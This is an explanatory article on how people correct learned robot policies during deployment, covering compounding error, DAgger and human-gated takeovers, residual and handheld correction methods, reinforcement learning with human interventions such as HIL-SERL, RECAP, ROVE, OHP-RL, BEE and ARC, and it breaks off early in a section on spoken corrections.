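# How people correct robots during deployment: explicit and implicit feedback

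## What it means to correct a robot in use

Robots that learn their skills from data still make mistakes during *deployment*, the period after training when they do real work for people. The people around them provide the signals to correct these mistakes. A person may take over the controls, show the movement again, say "not on that pile", push the arm aside, press a button, or just sigh and refold the towel. Researchers have tried to use all of these signals to change robots' behaviour, with uneven success. A *feedback channel* is a kind of human signal that a robot can use to change its behaviour.

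Even a very good robot can need people to step in during use. In autumn 2026, Memo, a mobile household robot from the American company Sunday, folded laundry in 20 homes it had never entered before. According to company figures reported in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* (周, 2026), Memo did 121 folding jobs with 1,860 garments over several weeks, and nobody steered it remotely for 99.8% of the working time. In the other 0.2%, a person stepped in, for less than three minutes on average.

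Such a robot acts according to its *policy*, the learned rule that maps what it senses to what it does next. For example, a policy might map a camera image of a crumpled shirt to the next small motion of the grippers. Robot makers commonly obtain a policy by *imitation learning*, in which people perform the task many times and a training algorithm fits a policy that predicts the action the person took in each recorded situation. The simplest form, *behaviour cloning*, uses only these recordings, with no trial and error and no expert on hand to help.

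Many recent policies are *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction such as "fold the shirts" into robot movements. According to *CARE* (2026), a method for teaching VLAs to recover from errors, existing models mainly produce movements in two ways. Some use diffusion or flow matching, which refines random noise step by step into a smooth motion. Others output the motion as a sequence of discrete symbols, much as a language model outputs words. Both kinds can fail repeatedly in the same way. *OopsieRecover* (2026), another correction method, lists collisions and dropped objects among the systematic failures of VLAs in deployment.

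A *reward function* gives a numerical score for how good an outcome or action is, such as one point for every garment that ends up flat on the stack. A *value function* estimates the total future reward to expect from a situation or an action. If ten garments are left and nine in ten folds succeed, the value is nine points, and it drops if the robot is about to knock the stack off the bed. The robot is not given a reward function for a particular household, so it may have to infer whether the family wants shirts sorted by colour or by owner.

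### Why a policy that worked in training fails in use

Robots make mistakes in homes partly because homes differ from training rooms. *ACT-2 Preview* (2026), Sunday's account of the model that runs its Memo robot, compares versions of the model that had the same final round of training but different amounts of earlier, broader training. The version with no broad training folded successfully in 96% of trials under familiar conditions but in 14% under unfamiliar ones. The gap disappeared in the version with all the broad training. In a larger test in unseen surroundings, the full model completed 778 of 785 folds, or 99.1%.

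So scale closes much of this gap, at least for laundry. But a load in the autumn deployment averaged about 15 garments, and at a 99.1% success rate per garment, about one load in eight would contain a failed fold if failures were independent. Sunday attributes the remaining shortfall to difficult cases and to failures that appear only when the policy runs repeatedly in the real world. Baraka, Idrees and colleagues argue more broadly in *Human-Interactive Robot Learning* that no amount of advance training will make a robot fail-proof around people, and that robots will always need adjusting to their users' preferences. The claim about training is a forecast about technology and could turn out wrong, but the claim about preferences is harder to dispute, since a policy can fold every shirt without error and still fold it in a way its owner dislikes.

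The robot's own actions cause the rest of the trouble. Suppose the gripper takes a sleeve two centimetres too low. The next fold then starts from a crooked shirt, which the human demonstrations rarely include, so the policy has little data on what to do. Its next action is likely to be worse, which leads to an even less familiar situation. Researchers call the mismatch between the situations in the training data and those the robot meets *distribution shift*, and the resulting build-up of errors *compounding error*.

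*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classical analysis. If a policy errs with probability ε in the situations an expert would encounter, and the loss at each step is at most 1, plain imitation over T steps can lose up to T²ε more than the expert. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains that the bound grows with the square of T because a learner that makes a mistake and cannot recover loses all the remaining steps. In a 100-step task with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a first mistake at each step, the expected loss is about 5 steps. Doubling the length of the task raises the loss to about 19 steps, nearly four times as much, because a mistake is about twice as likely and ruins about twice as many steps.

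The remedy that Ross and colleagues propose, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects the missing data:

1. Train a first policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the current policy run, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Have the expert give the right action for each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and repeat from step 2.

The training set now includes the crooked shirt and what a competent person would do about it. The extra loss falls to roughly uTε, where T is the length of the task, so it grows in proportion to that length. Here ε is the error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches, and u is the most loss a single wrong action can add if the expert acts from then on. If a mistake takes at most three steps to repair, an error rate of one in a thousand adds at most 0.3 steps over 100 steps and 0.6 over 200.

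This advantage depends on u, which measures how much one mistake can harm the rest of the task. It is small when the mistake is easy to fix, such as a crooked shirt. When a mistake can ruin everything that follows, as breaking a vase can, u grows with T and the advantage disappears. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* shows that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can guarantee error that grows more slowly than quadratically with T, even if it can consult the expert while it learns.

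Foster, Block and Misra later proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) that plain imitation can also achieve linear growth in error if the expert is deterministic, the same policy is used at every step, and training penalises the policy for giving low probability to the expert's action. Under those conditions, consulting the expert during learning isn't guaranteed to help without further assumptions about the policies. They still think that interaction probably has real practical benefits and that the usual assumptions are too coarse to capture them.

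Robots, however, move in continuous space, where errors can grow faster. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) showed that a smooth, deterministic imitator's errors can grow exponentially with task length, even in a system where disturbances die out on their own. The milder results assume that the imitator matches the expert's actions exactly most of the time, which is feasible for chess moves but not for gripper angles.

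Current methods reduce this problem. In simulations by Simchowitz and colleagues, diffusion policies helped, and *action chunking*, in which the policy commits to a short sequence of actions at once, helped further. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proves that in stable systems, long enough chunks keep compounding error bounded regardless of task length. It is less settled why chunking works. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) attributes the benefit mainly to later actions in a chunk depending on an earlier observation, made when less error had built up.

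The quadratic law is therefore one case among several and does not measure what Memo does. The argument for correction in use still holds. Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that in unstable systems, watching an expert is not enough in the worst case, whatever the algorithm. Sufficiently varied demonstrations can help, and corrections during deployment add variety where the policy needs it. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company that trains VLAs partly on such corrections, says it has an operator take over when the robot errs because the takeover shows what to do in situations that the policy itself brought about. The company adds that this works best for obvious mistakes, since the data can be no better than the person's timing and skill at the controls.

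### Changing the movement and changing the policy

A correction can change what the robot is doing now, and it can change what the robot will do next time. Some corrections do only one of these. Suppose Memo reaches for a shirt across its owner's coffee cup and she pushes the arm aside. Bajcsy's lecture *Sources of human feedback* reviews older control schemes for such contact. Some resist the push and some yield to it, but in all of them the robot afterwards resumes its original behaviour, so the push protects the cup only once. If the robot instead treats the push as evidence that its objective was wrong, it can revise the objective and plan a different path. A "bad job" button pressed after the fold is finished comes too late for this shirt and can only help with the next.

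The lasting change is harder to get right because a correction doesn't show why the person made it. The owner may have cared about the cup, the height of the arm or its speed. *OopsieRecover* is motivated by this difficulty. It points out that many existing methods store a correction as one more example of what to do in one situation, so they need many corrections in similar situations, whereas a person would extract a reusable principle from a few. *BEE* (2026), a method for training VLAs on physical robots, uses the consistency of the corrections as a clue to the reason. The policy stays close to the corrections where people correct the robot in the same way each time, and has more freedom where their corrections vary.

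Sunday reports that its model can learn a new folding technique from a single demonstration and apply it to a garment it had not seen during that training. If this holds generally, lasting changes will become easy to make. So far, it has been shown for four techniques, each taught to a separate copy of the model. A copy that learns quickly from one good example would presumably also do so from one misread correction.

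### Signals people mean to give, and signals they do not

*Explicit feedback* is a signal a person gives to direct, correct or rate the robot. Baraka and colleagues sort the common signals into demonstrations (showing the desired behaviour), corrections (indicating what to do differently after watching the robot), evaluations (scoring what it did) and rankings (ordering several attempts from better to worse). *Implicit feedback* is behaviour that the person did not mean as teaching but that still carries evidence about what they want. The difference depends on the person's purpose rather than the signal's physical form, since a wave of the hand may be meant to instruct the robot or to shoo a fly.

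*Towards Better Robot Learners* (Candon, 2025) illustrates the difference between explicit and implicit feedback with a robot helping a person make pizza. The person likes pepperoni under the cheese. If the robot hands over the cheese first, she may not bother to press the "bad job" button, but she might roll her eyes and set an ingredient aside. A robot that learns only from button presses would miss these reactions. Explicit feedback also interrupts people's own work, and Candon cites evidence that they give less of it as an interaction goes on. Implicit feedback takes no extra effort, but it is hard to interpret because the same expression can mean different things in different people, settings and cultures.

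A single correction can be both explicit and implicit feedback. When Memo's remote supervisor takes control because a sleeve is about to catch on the bedframe, the takeover is a deliberate command, and the movements that follow show how to move the sleeve clear. The decision to step in is also evidence that the robot was already in a bad situation, even though the supervisor did not intend to comment on the seconds before the takeover. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) describes a driving system that uses both kinds of feedback and lets the human decide when to take or return control. The system treats the human's recovery as a near-optimal path back to a good state, the state that prompted it as bad, and the robot's behaviour as good enough as long as the human does not intervene.

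### A common way to read the signals

To learn from an eye-roll as well as from a button, a robot needs some model of how people's wishes lead to what they do. The most widely shared one treats each signal as a choice. A person faces a set of options and tends to pick those with higher reward, though not reliably:

P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

Here r(c) is the reward the person assigns to option c, and the sum runs over all the options c′ she could have picked. The *rationality parameter* β sets how reliably she picks what she prefers. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and at large β she almost always picks the best option. The robot does not know r, so it uses the formula to infer r from her choice. For each of several hypotheses about what she wants, it calculates how probable the observed choice would be, then shifts its belief towards the hypotheses under which that choice was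 likely.

Suppose Memo's owner puts a folded blue shirt on a blue stack rather than an equally near mixed stack. One hypothesis is that she cares about sorting by colour and values the blue stack 2 units more than the mixed one. The other is that she is indifferent. With β = 1, her choice has a probability of e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88, under the first hypothesis and 0.50 under the second. The ratio is 1.76, so a robot that began with even odds that she cares now has odds of 1.76 to 1. With β = 0.1, which describes a person who chooses less consistently, the first probability is only 0.55 and the odds move to 1.10 to 1. About six such choices from this person would shift the odds as much as one from the more consistent person.

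Even a perfectly reliable chooser could not raise the odds above 2 to 1 here, because an indifferent person would pick the blue stack half the time anyway. The choice is stronger evidence when it takes effort, because people rarely go out of their way for something they do not care about. If the blue stack were across the room, and walking there subtracted 1 unit from its value to her under either hypothesis, the same choice would yield odds of about 2.7 to 1 at β = 1.

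Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that this one formula can cover many types of feedback. To add a new type, a designer specifies the options the person was choosing among and the robot behaviour that each option stands for. The second step is necessary because a reward function scores behaviour, so a sentence or a press of the off switch has no score until someone translates it into behaviour.

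| Signal | Options the person chooses among | Behaviour an option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two motions on show | The motion itself |
| Demonstration | Every motion she could have shown | The motion itself |
| Push on the arm | Every displacement she could have applied | The planned path, bent smoothly through the new point |
| Off switch | Switch off, or do nothing | Stopping where it is, or carrying on as planned |
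| Spoken instruction | Every instruction she could have given | Any path that fits the words |
| Approval or disapproval | Plus or minus | What the robot did, or what she had expected it to do |
| State of the room | Every state the room could be in | The past human actions that would have led to it |

The last row involves no signal in the ordinary sense. If a carpet on the shortest route is pristine, people have presumably been walking around it, so the robot has reason to do the same. In the paper's title, however, "implicit" means that the options are unstated. A demonstration is therefore both explicit feedback, because the person means to teach, and an implicit choice, because nobody lists all the other motions she could have shown. Jeon and colleagues describe the distinction between explicit and implicit feedback as one between information that people purposefully communicate and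 information that they leak.

Once different kinds of signals are on the same scale, a robot can combine them. If each signal depends only on what the person wants, the odds multiply, so two choices like the one with the blue shirt bring even odds to about 3.1 to 1. The type of correction a person chooses is also evidence. Hitting the off switch instead of giving the robot a gentle push suggests that stopping it mattered more than adjusting it.

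Jeon and colleagues warn that if the designer guesses wrong about the options, the robot can end up with a worse reward function than one written by hand. For example, Memo's owner may have put the blue shirt on the other stack only because the mixed stack was about to topple. A robot whose model contains only colour will treat that choice as evidence about colour, and if she avoids the leaning stack five times in a row, it will assign a high probability to a colour preference she may not have.

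## Taking over the controls and giving corrective demonstrations

A person who takes over the controls stops the robot's mistake and also shows how to recover from it. Few other corrections provide as much information in as little time. But the information is not always good, because people react late, fumble with the controls, and solve the immediate problem without thinking about how the recording will be used for training. Much of the recent research on takeovers is therefore about which parts of them a robot should learn from.

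### One takeover from start to finish

In one task from *Robot Learning on the Job* by Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2023), a robot arm has to pick up two gears and push each onto its shaft. A supervisor watches with a SpaceMouse, a small controller that moves and turns the gripper. Suppose the first gear goes on cleanly, but the second comes down tilted and catches on the shaft. Liu and colleagues put their operator's average reaction time at two seconds, during which the robot carries out about 15 more actions. When the supervisor moves the SpaceMouse, the human command replaces the policy's. The supervisor lifts the gear, levels it, lowers it again and lets go, and the policy carries on from there.

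The system automatically labels every recorded moment as an initial demonstration, a routine robot action, an intervention, or part of the stretch just before an intervention. It trains a new policy on all of this data while the old policy keeps working, then replaces the old policy with the new one. In this study, each round of deployment lasted until the new intervention data amounted to a third of the original demonstrations.

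Taking control is quick with a single arm and a SpaceMouse, but much slower with a humanoid robot that has two dexterous hands. In *ROVE* (2026), a training method from the Chinese company XPENG Robotics, a supervisor who expects a failure first pauses the robot. A second person, the operator, wears motion-capture equipment and sees the scene through a virtual-reality headset. The operator matches the robot's posture as closely as possible with their own body and fingers. The supervisor then switches control to the operator, and a filter smooths out any remaining mismatch so that the joints do not jerk. The operator starts from a position close to failure and finishes the task.

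### From copying corrections to weighting them

Researchers call this arrangement *human-gated* because the person decides when to take over and when to hand back control. It dates to HG-DAgger, which Michael Kelly and three co-authors published in 2019. The original DAgger requires an expert to label data, which is hard to do for an arm moving in real time. HG-DAgger instead lets the person take full control when the robot is heading toward failure, adds the recorded movements to the training data, and trains the policy to imitate them. Liu and colleagues kept the human gate, rather than letting the robot decide when to ask for help, because they wanted every task to succeed.

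Most deployment data shows the robot doing routine things well enough, so a policy trained on all of it equally would learn little from the rare human interventions. The Sirius system therefore weights each recorded action by the share of training its category should have, divided by that category's share of the data. Interventions make up half of the training. The 15 actions before each takeover get no weight, on the assumption that they contain the mistake. The original demonstrations keep their natural share, and routine robot actions make up the rest.

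If the data consists of 65% routine actions, 20% demonstrations, 10% interventions and 5% actions just before an intervention, the interventions get a weight of 50/10, or 5, and the routine actions a weight of 30/65, or about 0.46. One second of intervention therefore counts almost 11 times as much as one second of routine action. In two simulated tasks, policies did worse when interventions made up less or more than half of the training, presumably because a smaller share makes too little use of the interventions and a larger share leaves little variety.

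After three rounds, Sirius beat the best earlier methods by 8% in simulation and by 27% on a real arm that inserted gears and packed coffee pods. People also controlled the robot for a smaller share of the time with each round. In a simulated nut-assembly task, Liu and colleagues kept only 500 of more than 3,000 recorded runs, discarding those with the fewest interventions first, and the policy did at least as well and trained twice as fast. However, a single operator supplied all the corrections for each task, so the two-second reaction time and the benefit of the weights may partly reflect that person's habits. The supervisor also still had to watch the robot constantly.

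Human-gated takeovers remain in wide use, and some newer methods still learn recovery directly from them. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) puts RaC, a 2025 method for long tasks, in this group. But HG-DAgger and Sirius both depend on the person's actions being worth copying, and later experiments cast doubt on that assumption. In the *ROVE* experiments, a humanoid trained with HG-DAgger was hesitant and did worse than the same robot trained on demonstrations alone. In tests for *BEE*, ordinary DAgger lowered a phone-charging policy's success rate from 90% to 63%. Both teams were promoting rival methods and had less reason to tune the old method than their own, but they saw corrections make a policy worse on quite different robots.

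### Correcting during the run, or afterwards

The takeover itself causes some of the trouble. *Compliant Residual DAgger* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) explains that a person who takes the controls no longer knows what the policy was about to do. If the robot is pressing on something, the force changes abruptly at the switch. The person then needs a moment to adjust, and the recording includes that moment.

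Instead of taking over while the robot is running, a person can watch it fail, stop it, and record new demonstrations from similar starting positions. This approach is common because it needs only the equipment used for the original demonstrations. But the person has to guess at the situations the robot got into, and the new demonstrations may miss them or differ greatly from anything the policy would do.

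Xu and colleagues avoid both problems by keeping the policy running while the person nudges the arm with a handle mounted on its end. The arm gives way like a stiff spring. At the stiffness they chose, a push of ten newtons, about the weight of a litre of water, shifts it by roughly a centimetre. The person can feel through the handle which way the policy is driving the arm, and large corrections take a lot of force, so people tend to make small ones. A button on the handle marks when each correction starts and stops.

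The robot learns from this the difference between where the policy sent the arm and where the arm went. A small second network, a *residual policy*, predicts that difference and the contact force, and the robot adds the predicted difference to the original policy's output. The original policy plans once a second. The residual policy runs 50 times a second and also reads a force sensor, so it can react to a slipping contact that the original policy would not detect.

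The team tested this on two tasks that need accuracy and force, tipping up books lying flat on a shelf and stretching a belt over two pulleys. The original policies, trained on 150 demonstrations each, succeeded in 40% and 20% of trials. With 50 episodes of corrections, the robot reached 100% and 70%. When the same kind of network learned from full takeovers, it scored 45 and 30 percentage points lower, and the arm sometimes made large, noisy movements, such as pulling its fingers back before the book was standing.

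These figures somewhat overstate the method's benefit. Each comes from 20 trials. Force sensing accounts for much of the gain, since the best version without it scored 45 points lower on the books and 20 points lower on the belt. The residual network's scores also depended on a minor design choice, whether it received the original policy's planned action as an input. With that input it scored 100% on the books but only 25% on the belt, and without it 75% on the books and 70% on the belt. Xu and colleagues report the better version for each task. The evidence that a gentle correction works better than a full takeover is more convincing, because the two conditions used the same robot, handle and type of network.

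How the team used the corrections mattered as much as how it collected them. Averaged over collection methods, retraining the whole policy on old and new data together barely changed its success rate. Fine-tuning it on the corrections alone lowered the rate by 30 percentage points on the book task and 15 on the belt task. When the team updated the residual policy in small batches, similar to DAgger's repeated rounds, the operator had to make ever larger corrections. The final policy failed every time, whereas a single update with the same amount of data produced one that always succeeded.

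*RoboPocket* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets users correct a policy without a robot present. The user holds a smartphone fixed to a 3D-printed gripper shaped like the robot's. The phone sends its camera view to a server, which runs the current policy and returns the movement it would make. The phone then draws that path over the real scene as a row of virtual coins. If the coins lead to the wrong block, for example, the user performs the right movement with the handheld gripper. The server retrains the policy in the background, so the user can see what the updated policy would do within minutes.

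On a block-sorting task, Fang and colleagues compared this with DAgger on a real robot. Both started from 100 demonstrations and added 50 corrections. On a scale where 1 is a perfect run, the phone version scored 0.91 and the robot version 0.88, but that gap is too small to mean much over 20 trials. The time difference was clearer, with corrections averaging 56 seconds by phone and 92 seconds with the robot. The system also makes it easy to collect corrections in many places. Four people in four rooms each contributed 12 corrections to a shared policy, and the policy's score in the weakest room rose from 0.42 to 0.82.

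In a towel-folding test, correcting the robot after the fact made it worse. When an expert watched videos of the robot's failures and then recorded demonstrations to fix them, the score fell from 0.73 to 0.50. When the phone showed the path the current policy planned to take, the score reached 0.88. Fang and colleagues suggest that people who can see this path avoid recording misleading corrections. However, the path doesn't show force or friction, so the user cannot see that a grip will slip or that a belt needs more tension. RoboPocket would therefore be a poor way to correct the belt task, which is where the handle performs best.

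### Improving beyond the corrections

Even with better recordings, a robot that learns by imitation does no better than the person at the controls, and most people are clumsier with a SpaceMouse than with their own hands. *Reinforcement learning* can exceed this limit because it trains on the results of the robot's own attempts. The robot tries the task, a reward records whether it worked, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. Corrections still help because they bring the robot to situations from which it can succeed, which random attempts on a real arm would seldom reach.

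Jianlan Luo and three colleagues built HIL-SERL on this idea in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The robot practises on the real task, and a person takes over when it reaches a state where it is likely to fail. According to *BEE*, which builds on the same scheme, HIL-SERL saves every step in one dataset, also saves the corrected steps in a second, and takes half of each training batch from each. The algorithm learns a value function from this data and trains the policy to prefer actions with high values.

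The value function usually discounts later reward. With a discount of 1% per step, a success that would be worth 1 immediately is worth 0.61 after 50 steps and 0.37 after 100. Training therefore favors a faster method than the one the person showed, if the policy finds one.

In *OHP-RL*, Mo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran HIL-SERL and HG-DAgger on the same arm, so their results give an idea of what the reward adds. HIL-SERL pressed a bell in 98% of trials, compared with 64% for HG-DAgger. The gap was much smaller on the two harder tasks, pushing a ball to its target (36% against 26%) and moving a bag of sand (16% against 12%). HIL-SERL was also about twice as fast or better on all three tasks, taking 2.8 seconds to press the bell where HG-DAgger took 7.2.

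HIL-SERL also learns each task's policy nearly from scratch, which limits how long a task it can handle with little robot time. In the *BEE* experiments, it never succeeded on two tasks lasting up to a minute, one trained for 90 episodes and the other for 45, and the operator held the controls for more than 90% of the training. Its successors keep the scheme but try to make better use of the human data. *ReF-HIL* (2026), for example, starts each task with 20 successful demonstrations, then continues with practice and corrections. Others start from a VLA that can already do much of the task.

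Physical Intelligence took the VLA route. Its method RECAP, which Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe in *π*0.6*, combines demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and human takeovers. It works like this:

1. The robot attempts the task many times. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and an expert takes over in some of them.
2. A value function learns to predict, from the camera images, how many steps remain until success. The prediction is a negative number, so 100 remaining steps means a value of −100, and attempts heading for failure get a very low value.
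3. The system calculates the *advantage* of each short stretch of movement, meaning how much better things went than expected. If the value rises from −100 to −80 in 10 steps, the robot did 20 steps' worth of work in 10, and the advantage is +10. If it rises only to −95, the advantage is −5.
4. The VLA trains on all the data, good and bad, with a text label that marks each stretch as having a positive or a negative advantage. In use, the robot always runs with the label set to positive.

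Labelling attempts, rather than discarding the bad ones, lets the policy learn from the contrast between good and bad movements in the same situation. RECAP makes one exception to the calculation by giving every human correction the positive label, regardless of the value function's output.

Amin and colleagues tested the resulting model on folding laundry, making espresso and assembling cardboard boxes for a factory. The robot had 200 seconds for shirts and for espresso, 500 for mixed laundry and 600 for a box. Compared with the same model fine-tuned only on demonstrations, RECAP more than doubled successes per hour on mixed laundry and espresso, and it cut failures by about half. Success rates were roughly 90% or higher on every task except mixed laundry. In one demonstration, the robot made espresso for 13 hours. Two older ways of training on the same data, *advantage-weighted regression*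 and *proximal policy optimization*, performed much worse than RECAP on the shirts.

Correcting robots this way takes a lot of human work and computing time. Amin and colleagues collected 600 unaided attempts and 360 with takeovers in each of two rounds of box assembly, and one round of training took an average of about 200 hours on a high-end Nvidia processor. People also had to reset the scene and judge each result.

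It is hard to tell how much of the improvement the takeovers produced. Two rounds of shirt folding without corrections raised successes per hour by 50%. In another test without corrections, the robot learned to fold a shirt with its collar facing up in 97% of trials, after often getting this wrong. Amin and colleagues say that whether corrections or unaided practice helps more depends on the task, and that combining them generally works best. Takeovers also disrupt the robot's work, and Amin and colleagues do not expect them to improve subtler things such as overall speed. In their account, corrections fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it would not have found, and practice brings the remaining improvement.

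### When the correction is flawed

Giving every correction a positive label is safe only if people correct well. In *ROVE*, even skilled operators of a humanoid robot often began a takeover by pulling the hand back, hesitating, or taking time to get used to the robot's posture. A policy trained to imitate the whole takeover will learn the hesitation too.

ROVE therefore splits each takeover into an *adaptation* stage, which lasts until the operator starts to make steady progress, and a *recovery* stage, which runs from there to the end of the task. It gives the value function a heavy penalty at the boundary, so both the robot's mistake and the operator's fumbling after it count as steps towards failure. Only movements with an estimated advantage in the top 30% get the positive label, whether the human or the robot made them.

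The value function is also deliberately optimistic. Suppose half the recorded runs from a certain position finished in 20 more steps and the other half took 100. An ordinary average puts the value at −60, which makes a mediocre rescue look good. If outcomes better than the estimate count nine times as much as worse ones, the value is −28, close to the −20 of the fastest runs, and slow rescues look poor by comparison. The team also added videos of people doing the tasks with their own hands to give the value function more examples of good recovery.

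Over three rounds, success rose from 45% to 80% at wiping marks off a whiteboard and from 57% to 87% at putting bread in a toaster. ROVE also had a better average than RECAP on the same robot data, even though the team's version of RECAP gave positive labels only to what came after the fumbling. The evidence for exactly where to place the boundary is weaker. With otherwise identical settings, moving the penalty to the instant of takeover cut success on the whiteboard from 65% to 50%, but that is a difference of three successes in 20 trials.

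Mo and colleagues address a different flaw in corrections. A person in a hurry may move the arm somewhere safe without showing how to do the task. Such a correction is a bad example to copy, but it shows that the person preferred it to what the robot was about to do. Their method, OHP-RL, therefore stores both the human's action and the one it replaced. In training, it pulls the policy towards the human's action and away from the rejected one, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning from the task's reward.

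The strength of the pull varies with the situation. Let Q be the estimated value of an action. In a state where the person intervened, the strength aims at

β = σ(Q(human action) − Q(current policy's action)),

where σ is a curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. (This β has nothing to do with the rationality parameter.) When the human's action looks much better, β is close to 1. As the policy improves, β falls, though it is still 0.5 when the two actions look equally good, so the person's influence fades without disappearing. In states where nobody intervened, training pushes β towards zero.

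OHP-RL succeeded every time on the bell, 70% of the time with the ball and 68% with the sandbag. To test the idea about hurried corrections, the team then had operators on the sandbag task only steer the arm away from danger, without trying to help it towards the goal. OHP-RL's success rate fell from 68% to 52%. The rate for SiLRI, an earlier method that allows for poor corrections but still partly imitates them, fell from 66% to 30%. This is good evidence that poor corrections do less harm when the robot learns from them as preferences than when it imitates them as examples. But preferences cannot replace the reward, since the bell policy succeeded only 34% of the time with reward-based training switched off.

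Nobody has compared ROVE and OHP-RL directly, and they suit corrections with different faults. ROVE handles corrections that start badly and end well, but the operator has to complete the correction so that the value function can take its outcome into account. OHP-RL needs only the operator's action and the robot's planned action at each moment, so it can use a correction that doesn't lead to any particular outcome. But it treats the operator's action as the better one throughout a takeover until its own value estimates indicate otherwise, which would be wrong in the first few seconds of a humanoid takeover.

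*BEE* measures how consistent corrections are for each joint. When an operator lines up a charger with a phone, some joints of the arm move in much the same way every time, while others vary arbitrarily. A *correction model* learns to predict, for each joint, how a person would change the VLA's proposed movement and how widely such changes vary. Training then limits how far the policy may stray from the predicted correction. The limit is looser on joints where corrections vary more, so the reward has more influence there. To apply the limit, training divides each joint's deviation by that joint's variability and squares the result. A deviation of 0.1 thus counts as 4 where corrections typically vary by 0.05, but as only 0.44 where they vary by 0.15. On phone charging, the variability differed about threefold between joints, so the same deviation could count about nine times as much on one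 joint as on another.

The main comparison is between BEE and two methods that improve a VLA without retraining it. RLT, Physical Intelligence's follow-up to RECAP, is designed to improve one hard stage of a skill, such as lining up a screwdriver with a screw, in hours or even minutes of practice. DSRL searches for the random noise from which the VLA produces its best movements, and uses no human corrections.

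| Task | VLA before practice | DSRL | RLT | BEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone charging (critical phase only) | 90.0% | 93.3% | 58.3% | 100.0% |
| Hanging up a snack packet | 0.0% | 13.3% | 21.7% | 85.0% |
| Aligning a cloth (critical phase only) | 36.7% | 31.7% | 73.3% | 90.0% |
| Placing a bowl (simulated) | 28.3% | 30.0% | 76.7% | 90.0% |
| Average | 38.8% | 42.1% | 57.5% | 91.2% |

The 91.2% average combines different kinds of results, since one task is simulated and two are scored only on the critical phase. The snack packet gives the most informative result, because it is a complete task on a real robot and the VLA could not do it at all beforehand. RLT had no public code, so the *BEE* team wrote its own version. With about three times the data, that version reached 96.7% on phone charging, so BEE's advantage on that task is mainly that it learns faster. BEE also needed less help,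 with the operator in control for 30.5% of the training steps against 49.0% for RLT. On the cloth task, though, the operator's share was still 65%.

An operator can also be consistently wrong. If an operator always tilts the charger a little too far, BEE would hold the policy close to that error. Data from several operators might expose such a habit, and *BEE* lists multiple operators as a next step.

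### Learning when and where to correct

Of these studies, *When, Where, and What to Correct* (Singh, Caniot and colleagues, October 2026) takes the least information from the corrections. Its method, Adaptive Residual Correction (ARC), uses them to decide when a robot needs help and in which directions it should search for a better movement. The robot then finds the movement by trial and error. Much like the residual policy of Xu and colleagues, ARC leaves the original policy unchanged and adds small adjustments to it. It needs only eight to ten runs with human corrections per task.

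ARC learns when to adjust by training a *gate*, a classifier that switches the adjustments on and off. Singh and colleagues trained it on the five recorded moments before each correction began, when the robot was still in control, and the gate opened in all ten unaided test runs. During a correction, the person has already moved the arm into situations the robot will never encounter when it works alone, and a gate trained on those moments stayed shut in all ten runs.

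The gate's timing was less impressive than its record of opening at some point in a run, which is an easier test. On inserting a marker pen into a narrow groove, it caught 17 of 36 corrections (47%) in runs it had not trained on. Timing is hard to get right because fewer than 4% of the moments in that data came just before a correction.

The search for directions was more successful. A robot could in principle adjust the arm's seven joints in endless combinations, but just two or three combinations accounted for at least 96% of the squared size of people's corrections. ARC restricts its trials to these combinations and uses reinforcement learning to pick the adjustment that leads to success.

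Over 12 trials per task, successes rose from 7 to 12 for stacking trays, from 3 to 7 for inserting the marker, and from 2 to 8 for stacking cups, raising the average success rate from 33.3% to 75.0%. With so few trials, the individual figures are imprecise. For example, 7 successes out of 12 is compatible with a true success rate from about 32% to 81%. Inserting the marker ended up the least reliable task, as one might expect if its gate often stays shut, but the sample is too small to establish the cause.

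Singh and colleagues also trained a network to copy the human corrections directly and used it with the same gate. It succeeded 3, 5 and 3 times, so on the trays it did worse than no correction at all. They conclude that a correction is more useful as a guide to where to search than as a movement to repeat. The experiment supports this less firmly than it seems to, because the copying network hardly learned to predict what people did. Even when they limited it to the same few directions, its error on new examples fell by just 4%. Ten runs may have been too few to learn the corrections from, in which case the robot was acting on a poor guess at what the person would have done.

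Another weakness, which Singh and colleagues acknowledge, is that the gate learns from when one particular person chose to step in. A more nervous supervisor would have stepped in earlier and a more relaxed one later, and each would have produced a different gate.

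## Correcting a robot in words

People can correct a robot by speaking to it, which requires only a microphone and lets them give the reason for the correction. A takeover requires a controller in hand, and the robot has to infer why the person stepped in. But spoken corrections have to be translated into movement commands before the robot can act on them.

Systems that accept corrections in words differ in what the correction changes. "A bit to the left" can replace the robot's current instruction. "That's not trash" can change the plan of a robot clearing a table. "Keep the coffee away from the laptop" should change the robot's reward function, because the owner presumably wants this every time.

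### Replacing the current instruction

Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Yell At Your Robot*, built an early system of this kind for a two-armed robot that packed a plastic bag, made trail mix and scrubbed plates. Every four seconds, a high-level policy looks at recent camera images and picks a short instruction, such as "pick up the sponge". A low-level policy turns that instruction and the current images into joint movements. A spoken correction works like this:

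1. The person says "stop", and then "move a bit to the left".
2. The words replace the high-level policy's instruction.
3. The low-level policy carries them out. It can do so because its training included demonstrations of small adjustments, labelled with phrases of this sort.
4. The system saves the words together with the camera images, including those from the two seconds before the person spoke, to allow for reaction time.
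5. Later training teaches the high-level policy to choose those words itself in similar situations. The low-level policy does not change.

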